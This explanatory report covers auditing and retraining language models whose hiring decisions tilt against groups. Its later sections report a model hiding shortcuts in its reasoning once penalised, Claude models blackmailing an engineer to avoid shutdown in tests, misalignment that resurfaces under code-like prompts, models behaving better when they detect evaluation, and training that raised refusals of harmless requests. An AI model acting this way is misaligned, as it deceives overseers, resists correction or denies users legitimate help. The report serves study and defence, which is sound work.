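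The cause is unclear. The examples used in the first stage contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. The base model cannot follow instructions, so it had to continue a first-person description instead. This difference in prompts could explain part of the first increase but not the later ones. A model that makes a character a woman does not necessarily favour women, so Gadhia and colleagues show a change in the model's defaults, but their results do not meet any part of the test.

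A more direct way to separate the two sources is to swap the post-training data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two older models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both models' instruction data, using three random seeds. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, which suggests that patterns from the original training text survive post-training. But most of these biases are errors of reasoning, not preferences between groups, and the study does not address the three-part test. Nobody appears to have run the same swap on a recent model with a hiring task.

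### Choices that may not be coherent

A tilt can also be real without reflecting a preference. Models may choose Amazon's cloud services often because the training text mentions them often, and a model may favour the first option in a list whatever that option is. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang and colleagues removed the effect of position and still found that models had similar tastes. The median rank correlation between two models' preferences for types of question was about 0.79. This agreement is unlikely to be noise, but it could come from similar training text or post-training.

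Yamin and colleagues offer a stricter test of whether choices are coherent. In the medical tasks described earlier, a model could also defer the decision, so its choices implied penalties for deferring, missed cases and false alarms. The researchers counted how many decisions fitted these inferred penalties and how many fitted the penalties the model reported when asked. For the last column, they added the model's own probability estimate from a separate session to the prompt and calculated the penalties again.

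| Model | Reported costs (%) | Inferred costs (%) | Inferred costs with own estimate shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 94.5 |

The inferred error weights describe the models' decisions better than the models' own accounts do, but they have an advantage because the researchers fitted them to those same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, which is consistent but gives little evidence of how they weigh errors. A stable preference should not change when the prompt adds the model's own estimate but no new medical evidence, yet the inferred weights changed substantially.

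The inferred costs also predicted moderately well how much a model's decisions would improve when it was told to use particular costs (a correlation of 0.56), but not how much they would improve when it was given accurate probabilities (−0.26). The models' choices are therefore orderly enough to study, but this evidence is too weak to conclude that each model has a fixed set of values. Before relying on a preference inferred from one set of choices for part 3, auditors should check whether it predicts another set.

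### Locating where a tilt enters the reasoning

When a model reasons before it decides, an auditor can look for where in the reasoning the tilt appears. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, did this by resampling. They cut the written reasoning off at a sentence, let the model continue from there, and compared how often it reached each decision with and without that sentence. If a model recommends an interview in 50% of continuations that start just before a sentence and 35% of those that start just after it, the sentence has lowered the chance by 15 percentage points.

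They applied this to Qwen3-8B, using eight of Karvonen and Marks's hiring prompts on which the model's answers varied. Each resume appeared under four names, and the model reasoned about each version 500 times. The researchers then grouped similar sentences from the reasoning and measured their effects. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified pushed the model towards rejection, as did mentions of strengths unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish.

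Sentences that helped a candidate tended to appear more often for Black women than for White men, although the correlation was weak (0.25). In a separate statistical analysis, which sentences the model wrote accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect, and the result was significant for five of the eight resumes. This suggests that much of the tilt enters through what the model comments on before it reaches a verdict. The 77.5% may be too high, because a sentence like "the answer is no" nearly always accompanies a rejection without causing it, and the analysis would count such sentences if they were among the groups.

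The method shows where a tilt enters but not why, and the study is evidence for part 2 only. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, then copied part of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model chose the wrong answer. An auditor could similarly copy reasoning about a northern applicant into a prompt about a southern one. If the decision stayed the same as for the northerner, the tilt would be in the reasoning, but if it changed with the applicant, the region would also be affecting the decision directly.

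### A decision procedure

An auditor can separate the four explanations in five steps, provided that each test has enough pairs to tell a tilt from chance.

1. **Vary the wording and order.** If the tilt disappears or changes direction, the model probably has no preference. At least one wording should state the applicant's region openly. A tilt that stays just as large counts against an unnoticed attribute.
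2. **Add a neutral control.** Replace one northern town with another. If this affects decisions as much as replacing a northern town with a southern one, the model is probably responding to particular towns or to random variation. A clearly larger effect for region counts against that version of the no-preference explanation.
3. **Compare with the base model.** Use the same prompt format for both versions, and first check that the base model responds to qualifications. If it does but shows no tilt, that counts against masking. If its tilt is already as large relative to qualifications, that counts against a new tilt. Outsiders usually cannot do this for closed models, and an older release is not a substitute for the base model.
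4. **Measure the stated side in the same model.** In separate sessions, ask whether it favours any region, then have it choose between regions many times. If it openly says that it favours southerners, the preference is not suppressed. If it denies any preference but keeps choosing southerners, the auditor has the separate measure that part 3 requires. Choices that show no pattern, or that favour northerners, count against a general preference for southerners.
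5. **Test unrelated tasks.** The model could summarize disputes between northern and southern councils, or write the same program for clubs in both regions. If southerners do better throughout, that is the strongest evidence against the no-preference explanation, even if the pattern began in the training text. If the tilt appears only in resume screening, the auditor should report a bias in that task and not a suppressed preference.

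## Training stated and actual behaviour to agree

Once an audit has shown that a model acts on a preference it denies, its developer can use explanation training, which teaches the model to predict its own behaviour accurately, or behaviour training, which teaches it to act as it says it does. If a model favours southern applicants but denies it, explanation training should make it admit this, and behaviour training should make it stop favouring them.

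Explanation training acts on part 1 of the three-part test, so the preference is no longer suppressed, but northern applicants still lose interviews. Behaviour training acts on part 2 by removing the tilt against them. If a developer instead penalizes the model whenever it mentions an applicant's region, the model may only learn to stop mentioning it, which leaves the tilt in place and makes it harder to find.

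### Penalizing the admission

Google made this mistake in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The run penalised shortcuts, which earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid it by not mentioning the shortcut.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change.

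The 61% refers to vocabulary, not the share of shortcuts the model hid; it still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. But a developer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, and it concerns cheating, not preferences between groups, so it meets no part of the three-part test. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

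Training only a model's final answers may still change what it writes in its reasoning. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments that penalized only the final answer. When a model lost reward for mentioning in its answer that it had cheated, it left the cheating out of its chain of thought too. Training a model to give neutral answers also targets the final answer, so it could help explain why the reasoning in hiring audits rarely mentions race or gender, though nobody appears to have tested this.

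### How Self-CTRL compares statements with behaviour

Most training scores each answer separately. A model can learn a good reply to "Do you treat applicants equally?" and also learn to screen resumes, without any part of its training linking the two. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, link them through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. Their method has four steps:

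1. **Ask about the self.** The model describes how it handles a type of request, such as one that could invoke stereotypes.
2. **Give it a case.** In a separate prompt, the model receives a real request of that type. It does not see its description.
3. **Score the pair.** A program or another model judges how well the description fits the response. This is the consistency score, φ.
4. **Update the model.** Training makes high-scoring descriptions more likely, or high-scoring responses, or both.

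Each side has its own loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

behaviour loss = −average of (log probability of the response × φ)

explanation loss = −average of (log probability of the description × φ)

total loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

The behaviour loss contains only the probability of the response, so reducing it moves responses towards the descriptions. The explanation loss does the reverse. A λ of 1 trains only behaviour, 0 trains only explanations, and 0.5 weights the two losses equally.

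To train the descriptions, the researchers sample several for each question and compare each one with the model's most likely response. Training then makes descriptions that score above the group's average more likely. To train behaviour, they sample several responses and compare each one with a single description.

### Learning to report the bias of a coin

The first experiment used imaginary coins because the right answer is known exactly. Pres and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to produce strings of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 10% and 90%. They also taught the model to state that probability for 50 of the coins, but trained it only on flips for the other 50.

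The researchers then applied explanation training to 40 of the coins for which the model had seen only flips. The model stated a probability p, and the score measured how well p predicted 100 flips that the model itself had generated:

φ = (heads × log p + tails × log(1 − p)) ÷ 100

Suppose the model produces 70 heads in 100 flips. Stating a 70% chance of heads scores −0.61, stating 50% scores −0.69, and stating 90% scores −0.76. The answer that matches the model's behaviour scores highest, and the researchers never have to supply the coin's true probability.

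R² is 1 if every stated probability is exactly right and 0 if the statements are no better than giving the average for every coin. On the 40 coins used in the explanation training, R² against the model's own flips rose from −0.23 to 0.65. On the ten coins left out of that training, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A comparison model that had learned the true probabilities of the 40 coins reached 0.62 on the same ten. The model therefore seems to have learned something general about describing its own tendencies, although ten coins is a small test.

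An R² in this range still allows large errors. For ten coins with biases spaced evenly between 10% and 90%, it corresponds to a typical error of about 15 percentage points. If a model favours one group two to one in hiring, 67% of the discordant pairs favour that group, compared with 50% for a fair model. If a model described its hiring decisions with the same accuracy, its descriptions could barely distinguish these two cases.

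### Learning to follow a stated rule

In the second experiment, the same model stated rules about which requests it would refuse. Pres and colleagues trained it on 756 requests about topics such as privacy, discrimination and dangerous activity. No formula can be used to check whether a response follows a rule written in ordinary language, so they used a jury of eight copies of the model. They gave each copy a different moral outlook, such as judging by consequences or by duties, and φ was the jury's average verdict.

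To test how well the rules predicted the model's behaviour, the researchers gave them to an outside auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The auditor read a rule and wrote new requests that the model would refuse if it followed that rule. Before training, the model refused only 36% of these requests. After explanation training, it refused 92%, and it still complied with 99% of the requests that its rules allowed.

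Gemini also predicted the model's responses to 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the rules. Pres and colleagues report how much of the possible improvement the rules provided:

gain = (accuracy with the rule − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

The gain was −0.09 for the original model, so the model's own rules made Gemini's predictions slightly worse. After explanation training, the gain was 0.81. Gemini was right about 73% of the time without the rules, so a gain of 0.81 implies an accuracy of about 95% with them.

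Behaviour training had its largest effect on safety. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it cut the share of successful attacks from 15.0% to 0.5%. Training with equal weights cut the share to 3.5%, and the model's rules still helped predict its behaviour, with a gain of 0.66. After behaviour training alone, the gain was −0.29. The researchers suggest that this training moved the model towards ordinary caution, which Gemini could predict without reading the vague rules.

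The training that improved safety also increased refusals of harmless requests. Behaviour training raised the refusal rate from 1% to 10%, and equal weights raised it to 7%. Pres and colleagues describe the increase as small, but a 10% rate would annoy most users. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within about two points of the original scores.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit of behaviour training came from comparing responses with stated rules. Behaviour training raised correct refusals to 62% on the requests the auditor wrote, but a simpler method, in which the model judged its own responses without a stated rule, did slightly better.

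Neither experiment covers hiring, summaries or tool choice. Pres and colleagues measured cases where the model breaks a rule it has stated, which is close to part 1 of the three-part test. They did not vary an irrelevant detail for part 2 or measure a preference separately for part 3.

### When explanation training weakens the promise

One published example resembles a hiring task. A user asks the model to read university applicants' personal statements and say whether minority candidates might struggle with the programme's "traditional values". The original model's rule is that it will not promote discrimination, yet it offers to do the analysis. The jury gave the rule and response a score of 0 as a pair.

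After explanation training, the model still offers to help a university screen out minorities, but its stated rule has changed. The rule now excludes suicide instructions, recipes for explosives and the home addresses of public figures. It no longer excludes screening out minorities, though it doesn't state that the model might help with this. Behaviour training made the model refuse the request and offer help with a fair assessment instead.

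The jurors gave the changed rule a perfect score, although Pres and colleagues had told them to vote "No" if a rule did not address the request. A rule about explosives has little to do with admissions, so the jurors seem not to have followed that instruction. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that small models made noisy jurors and expect larger ones to do better.

An auditor who looked only at the consistency score would count this as a success. After explanation training, developers should therefore compare the model's old and new statements to check whether it has disclosed the behaviour or only narrowed its claim.

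### Applying the method to resumes

In a hypothetical example, a model screens 1,000 pairs of resumes that differ only in the name, one White-coded and one Black-coded. It gives both candidates the same answer in 942 pairs, approves only the candidate with the White-coded name in 39, and approves only the candidate with the Black-coded name in 19. The model says that names do not affect its decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo's decisions followed roughly this pattern in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues.

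If a judge compares this statement with each of the 1,000 pairs in turn, it fits 942 of them, and the score is 94.2%. This score doesn't show which group the model favours, because a model would get the same score if its 58 discordant pairs split evenly or favoured Black-coded names by two to one. Scoring this way could even discourage an honest answer, because a judge who looked for favouritism towards White-coded names in each pair would find it in only 39.

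Pres and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss rare behaviours and patterns that take many samples to detect. A tilt in hiring is rare and takes many samples to detect. They trained on ten examples at a time, and more than half of all batches of ten resume pairs would contain no discordant pair.

For explanation training, the coin score offers a way out. The developer can ask the model how many of 1,000 such pairs it would decide differently, and in whose favour, then score its numbers against the counts. With natural logarithms, averaged over the 1,000 pairs, three possible answers score as follows:

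| The model's answer | White-coded only | Black-coded only | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names almost never matter | 1 | 1 | −0.403 |
| Names matter, but evenly | 29 | 29 | −0.262 |
| Names matter, two to one | 39 | 19 | −0.258 |

The true answer scores highest, but most of the improvement comes from stating that names matter at all. Stating the direction adds only 0.004. The developer should therefore also score the discordant pairs separately. On those 58 pairs, the true answer scores −0.63 and an even split scores −0.69, a larger difference that training can use more easily.

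For behaviour training, the developer keeps the statement fixed and changes the decisions. The reward needs one term for agreement within pairs and another for balance across them. With b and c as the two counts of discordant pairs, a suitable penalty for imbalance is:

penalty = ((b − c)² − (b + c)) ÷ (number of pairs)²

Even a fair model rarely splits its discordant pairs exactly in half. Subtracting b + c removes the part of (b − c)² that chance would produce on average, so a fair model has an average penalty of zero. In the example, the numerator is 20² − 58 = 342.

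Training needs both terms. With only the imbalance penalty, the model could offset one unfair decision with another in the opposite direction. The agreement term alone would barely penalize a small but consistent bias.

A developer with access to the model's probabilities can use a less noisy measure. A model might approve both candidates in a pair but give "yes" a probability of 93% for one and 90% for the other. Averaging these differences over all the pairs includes the 942 pairs that the yes-or-no count ignores, so the batches can be smaller. The developer should still check the final decisions, because those are what applicants experience.

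### Trivial solutions

A model can score well on consistency without becoming fair or informative, for example by being vague. In early versions of Self-CTRL, the model often drifted towards the same principle for every topic, such as "be safe", which fits almost any response. In hiring, an equivalent would be "I judge every applicant on merit." Pres and colleagues countered this by asking for specific criteria and by using jurors with conflicting outlooks, who should disagree about a vague rule. For resumes, asking for a number works better, because a wrong number lowers the model's score.

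Training also fails to remove vague rules when the training cases are too easy. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the model complied with nearly everything, so a vague rule scored as well as a precise one. Its rules became only slightly better at predicting its refusals. A set of resumes that the model would approve under any name has the same problem, so training needs applicants near the borderline.

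Another trivial solution is blanket refusal, since a model that says it refuses everything and then does so is perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues added a reward for engaging with a request unless the stated rule calls for refusal, and they kept training the model on ordinary instructions. In hiring, the equivalent is to reject or approve every applicant, which leaves no discordant pairs. The developer should therefore also reward the model for distinguishing strong applicants from weak ones, and check that its approval rate does not drift.

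The most serious case is a model that states a preference for White-coded names and then favours them. It scores high on consistency because its statement is accurate, but the score doesn't show whether the statement or the behaviour should change. For race and gender in hiring, the statement should stay neutral and the decisions should change to match it. For a coding agent that tends to pick one cloud supplier, an accurate statement may be enough, because the user can then ask for another. Political summaries are more like hiring, since the reader usually has no chance to correct the bias.

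### Correcting the model's internal representation

Developers can also reduce a tilt without retraining. In the hiring audit described earlier, Karvonen and Marks tested affine concept editing, which changes the numbers inside the model while it reads a resume. At each layer, a model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The method assumes that race and gender each correspond to a direction in the space of these lists, and it works as follows:

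1. Run the model on made-up hiring, credit and similar decisions in which people differ in race, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number by its usual spread, so that a few naturally large ones do not dominate, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the race direction, u.
3. Measure how far along u each group's average lies, and take the midpoint, m.
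4. When the model reads a real resume, move every activation v along u until it reaches the midpoint. Do the same for gender.

The correction is a single formula, where v·u is the position of v along the direction:

corrected v = v − (v·u − m) × u

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and m = 3. The activation (5, 2) lies at 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6 along u, which is 1.6 above m. The correction subtracts 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (4.04, 0.72), which lies at 3. Activations for resumes with White-coded and Black-coded names end up at the same point along u, while differences in other directions remain.

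Moving activations to the midpoint does less damage than setting them to zero along u. In early tests, zeroing worked for Gemma 2 and Mistral but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

Every prompt in the audit already included an instruction against bias, so the results measure the correction's effect beyond any effect of that instruction. The correction reduced the gaps in the four open-weight models from as much as 11 points to less than one point in most settings and at most 2.5 points in any setting. In settings that had shown little bias, it changed the average approval rate by at most 1.8 points.

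The cost in general knowledge depended on the model:

| Model | Points lost on MMLU | Score with correction (%) | Score without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.8 | 79.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 75.2 | 75.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.7 | 69.5 | 73.2 |

This is a good trade for the first two models. A loss of 3.7 points is harder to accept in a general assistant, although a company could switch the correction on only for screening. MMLU also does not measure how well a model judges applicants, and a stable approval rate does not guarantee that the model still approves the best applicants.

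The correction appears to work better than instructions, at least for these models. Instructions have to work in every combination of employer, job and selection rule, and they failed in several. The correction seems to depend less on wording, since Karvonen and Marks estimated the directions from made-up cases and applied them to real resumes. That is encouraging because an earlier method they cite, by Nguyen and Tan, roughly halved racial bias in two small models but generalised poorly to new prompt formats.

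The correction is also limited because it requires access to the model's internals, which most employers renting a closed model do not have. It removes only the attributes that someone has thought to estimate, and Karvonen and Marks covered two racial groups and two genders. The upper limit on the remaining gap in their tests, 2.5 points, is slightly larger than the 2.1-point racial gap that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo.

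The method seems to conflict with the work of Sun and colleagues, who reduced stereotyped answers by strengthening a model's representation of race. The likely reason is that their model often failed to represent race, while the hiring models did represent it and it influenced their decisions. A developer should find out which problem a model has before choosing a remedy, because removing the race direction from a model that already fails to represent race could make its answers worse.

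Karvonen and Marks did not test what the corrected models say about themselves. The correction acts on part 2 of the three-part test. If it works, a model's claim to be neutral becomes more accurate even if the claim itself stays the same.

### Which kinds of training carry over

If a developer trains a model on name-swapped resumes until it stops favouring some names over others, the model may have become fairer in general, or it may have learned only how to handle such resumes. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined the same problem for a different failure in *Teaching Claude Why*. Some of Anthropic's older Claude models took seriously unethical actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers tried several kinds of training, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often the trained model still misbehaved in three such tests.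 The amount of training text is given in tokens, which are short pieces of words.

| Training examples | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22 |
| The model resists similar temptations | 30 | 15 |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3 |
| A larger set of these | 85 | about 1 |
| The model advises users on their dilemmas | 3 | 1 or less |

Examples of good behaviour had little effect by themselves, even though they closely resembled the test. Examples in which the model also explained its values worked much better. In the advice examples, the model only talked to users about their problems and never faced a temptation itself, yet training on them matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The results depended heavily on the quality of the answers, and misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step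 in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles.

The difference was clearer in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while training on the advice examples gave the best overall result. They report the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a slightly later model.

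Training a model on texts about Anthropic's principles and stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, even though none of these documents were written to resemble the tests. With a large set of them, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement from such documents survived later reinforcement learning. The researchers warn, however, that a model may memorize its principles without adopting them, which would produce a gap between what it says and what it does.

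For hiring, training on the audit's own resumes could ruin the audit, because the measured gap would shrink and nobody would know whether the bias remained in summaries or code. It is less certain whether the more successful methods would work. Teaching a model to give good advice reduced blackmail, but GPT-4 already rejected openly biased statements and still made biased decisions. More training on good advice might only make such a model's denials more convincing. Kutasov and colleagues did not study preferences between groups, so their work does not address any part of the three-part test.

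### The case for consistency and the objections to it

*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026), which shares several authors with Self-CTRL, argues more broadly that training should score groups of related answers together, because many failures can't be seen in a single answer.

For bias, they pair two prompts that contain the same question and differ only in the user's background. The answers should not "predictably differ" with that background, and a single pair cannot show that a difference is predictable. Their general formula can score any number of answers together, so it covers the penalty for imbalance in the resume example.

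One objection is that the method only moves the difficulty from specifying good answers to specifying what counts as consistent. The position paper replies that checking whether two answers agree is usually easier than producing the right ones. This is convincing for simple cases, such as two versions of the same factual question. It is less convincing for hiring, where the natural pair-by-pair check misses the tilt, and for rules in ordinary language, where the jury in Self-CTRL accepted an irrelevant rule.

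Consistency may also make a model rigid. A good assistant adapts to each user, and training it to ignore a user's background could remove useful differences along with unfair ones. For instance, a question about benefits may need a different answer for a disabled user. Pres and colleagues say researchers still need to learn when consistency helps and when it harms. They also cite experiments by Africa and Mani in which consistency made models more likely to flatter users.

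Their most speculative concern is that a model may learn to describe itself accurately in many situations by forming a stable picture of what it is and how people treat it. It could then become better at recognizing when developers are training or testing it, and behave well only at those times. The researchers reply that deception would be harder to sustain if the training covered enough different situations, and that a model trained to explain itself might simply report a hidden aim. But if every situation in training looked like a test, a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would also score well on consistency.

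## Checking that the training worked

A developer that has trained a model to stop favouring southern applicants still has to find out whether the tilt has gone from all the model's work or only from resumes like those in the training. This takes a plan, which the developer should write before training begins:

1. **Fix the tests and the limit.** Write down every test and the largest gap that would still count as success.
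2. **Measure before and after.** Record both what the model says and what it does, with the same prompts and settings each time.
3. **Hold out whole task types and cues.** Keep some kinds of work, and some ways of indicating region, out of the training altogether.
4. **Add realistic context.** Use the documents and instructions that a real employer would use.
5. **Look for side effects.** Check for a tilt in the opposite direction, more refusals and lost ability.
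6. **Ask the model about itself again.** Compare its new answers with its new behaviour.
7. **Keep checking after release.** Repeat the measurements on real use.

### Setting the limit before training

A developer that chooses its tests after seeing the results can easily end up keeping only the ones that went well. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) guarded against this in *Strangers to Themselves*, a study of whether models can predict their own behaviour. They developed their methods on one part of the data and wrote down their claims before looking at the rest. In the first part, models' predictions seemed to fit their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour, mainly on two of the nine tests, but the advantage on those two tests disappeared in the second part.

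The limit should be tighter for a more selective model, because a one-point gap means northerners lose a larger share of their interviews when few people get them. The limit should apply in both directions, so that a model that starts to favour northerners also fails.

The developer can also train a control copy of the model on unrelated text for the same length of time and run the same tests. If the control copy's gap shrinks just as much, the examples about fair hiring were probably not the cause.

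### How many pairs the check needs

The number of pairs determines how precisely the developer can measure the gap. If d is the share of discordant pairs, g the gap and n the number of pairs, the 95% confidence interval extends this far on either side of the measured gap:

margin = 1.96 × √((d − g²) ÷ n)

For a gap of a few points, g² is so small that it can be ignored. Suppose that 5.8% of pairs are discordant, as they were for GPT-3.5-turbo in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues. A margin of half a percentage point then requires:

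n = 1.96² × 0.058 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 8,900 pairs

With 1,000 pairs, the margin is about 1.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

If training works well, the model will probably give different answers in fewer pairs, so the developer will need fewer pairs in total. If the answers differ in 2% of pairs, about 3,100 pairs would give the same half-point margin. But nobody knows the new share in advance, so planning with the old one is safer.

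The developer has to allow for error in both measurements when calculating how much the gap has changed. With 8,900 new pairs in each measurement, the margin of error for the change is about 0.7 points.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the original gap was two points and the developer tests the trained model on 1,000 pairs. The model approves only the southerner in 34 pairs and only the northerner in 24. The gap is now one point, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.24, so the developer could report no significant difference between the regions.

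The confidence interval runs from −0.5 to +2.5 points, so it includes both zero, which would mean that the training had removed the tilt, and two, which would mean that the training had achieved nothing. A significance test checks whether the data rule out a gap of zero, and a small test rarely has enough data to do that. If developers treated a non-significant result as success, they would have an incentive to run the smallest test possible.

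The developer should instead require the whole confidence interval to lie within the limit. With a limit of one point and a margin of half a point, the measured gap has to be between −0.5 and +0.5. A model with no tilt would pass about 95% of the time, one with a true gap of half a point about half the time, and one with a true gap of one point about 2.5% of the time. A developer who wants to reliably approve models with half-point gaps needs more pairs. With only 1,000 pairs, no model with 5.8% discordant pairs could pass, because the interval would be three points wide and the allowed range is two points wide.

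Requiring a pass on several tasks makes the check stricter. If a model has no tilt on any of ten tasks and has a 95% chance of passing each, it has about a 60% chance of passing all ten. Using about 13,000 pairs per task would raise the chance of passing all ten to 95%. Retesting only the failed tasks is an alternative, but it also gives a biased model a second chance to pass, so researchers have to state in the plan beforehand when a retest is allowed and how it counts.

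### Holding out tasks and cues

Testing on new resumes shows little if they look like the training resumes. If the training resumes revealed an applicant's region through a home town, the tests should also reveal it through schools, sports clubs or dialect. They should include other tasks, such as awarding grants or summarizing disputes between councils. In *Teaching Claude Why*, training on cases that resembled a test improved results on that test but not on a broader audit.

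A developer can use each held-out task only once to check that the training worked. If the model fails on grants and the developer then trains it on them, the next check needs a different kind of work.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that a model can do well on standard tests and still be misaligned. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment, and tried several ways of keeping the bad behaviour from spreading beyond code, including mixing in ordinary helpful conversations. The models then looked almost normal on the standard questions, but the bad behaviour came back when the prompt asked for the answer in a format that resembled the insecure code. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of the questions in that format, compared with less than 0.4% without that format.

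Training the models on good examples afterwards did not solve the problem either. Even after training on 10,000 harmless conversations, models first trained on insecure code could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code.

As the share of insecure code grew, misbehaviour in the code-like format rose on average, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Because the average doesn't show these differences, a developer should report the result for each task as well as the average.

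The experiments are small and artificial. Dubiński and colleagues point out that the remedies may still be worthwhile because they also reduced misbehaviour in the contexts that triggered it. The study is not about preferences between groups, so it meets no part of the three-part test.

The study suggests where to look for a preference that seems to have gone. The researchers knew which cues to try because they had planted the bad behaviour, but a developer rarely knows where a preference for southerners came from. If the model picked it up from news stories about factory closures in the north, the preference might survive in prompts that read like local news, even after disappearing from resume screening. Testing several styles of document gives the developer a better chance of finding it.

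### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that treats applicants fairly only when it suspects a test would pass every check described so far. Corrective training could even encourage this behavior if the model learns that two nearly identical resumes usually mean someone is measuring its fairness.

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and it warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs of one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators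 were reading its chain of thought.

A model can consider that it may be being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic used a narrower measure, looking for signs inside Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how large the effect on behaviour is, or whether it makes the model look better or worse.

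In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest in models that often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test produced no significant change, but telling it a purpose for the test changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether that purpose was correct.

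A forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), reports a much stronger effect from a single sentence. peralice gave two Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The sentence cut cheating from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one task. It may still fit with Hsu and Arnesen's findings, because a sentence that mentions measuring behaviour reveals part of the task's purpose.

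A hiring audit can use the same method. The developer runs the paired test, then repeats it with an added sentence saying that the test measures fairness between regions. If the gap is three points without the sentence and close to zero with it, the model can treat applicants evenly but does so only when the prompt says fairness is being tested. An unchanged gap is reassuring only if the model had not already identified the first run as a possible fairness test.

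These studies of evaluation awareness are a reason for caution about a clean result on part 2 of the three-part test. They do not address the test itself, because none of them measures preferences between groups. AISI applied the same caution to its own tests of whether Claude models sabotage safety research. Two of the models never did so spontaneously, but AISI wrote that it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognized the evaluation.

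### Making tests look like ordinary work

Conventional tests are easy to recognize. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and classify each as coming from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, made most of the tests recognizable.

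Many resume audits also have such features, including bare prompts, made-up applicants and a demand to answer only "yes" or "no". A developer can replace these with an employer's actual instructions, a full job advertisement and resumes with the usual clutter. Realistic context can also reveal a bias that doesn't appear with a bare prompt, as it did when Karvonen and Marks added company details.

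The developer can then check the result as Williams and colleagues did. In a separate session, the model reads a mix of audit and real transcripts and labels each one as a test or real. If it flags 60% of the audit transcripts and 5% of the real ones as tests, the audit needs more work. Very realistic tests seem possible even for complicated tasks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated research work that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data.

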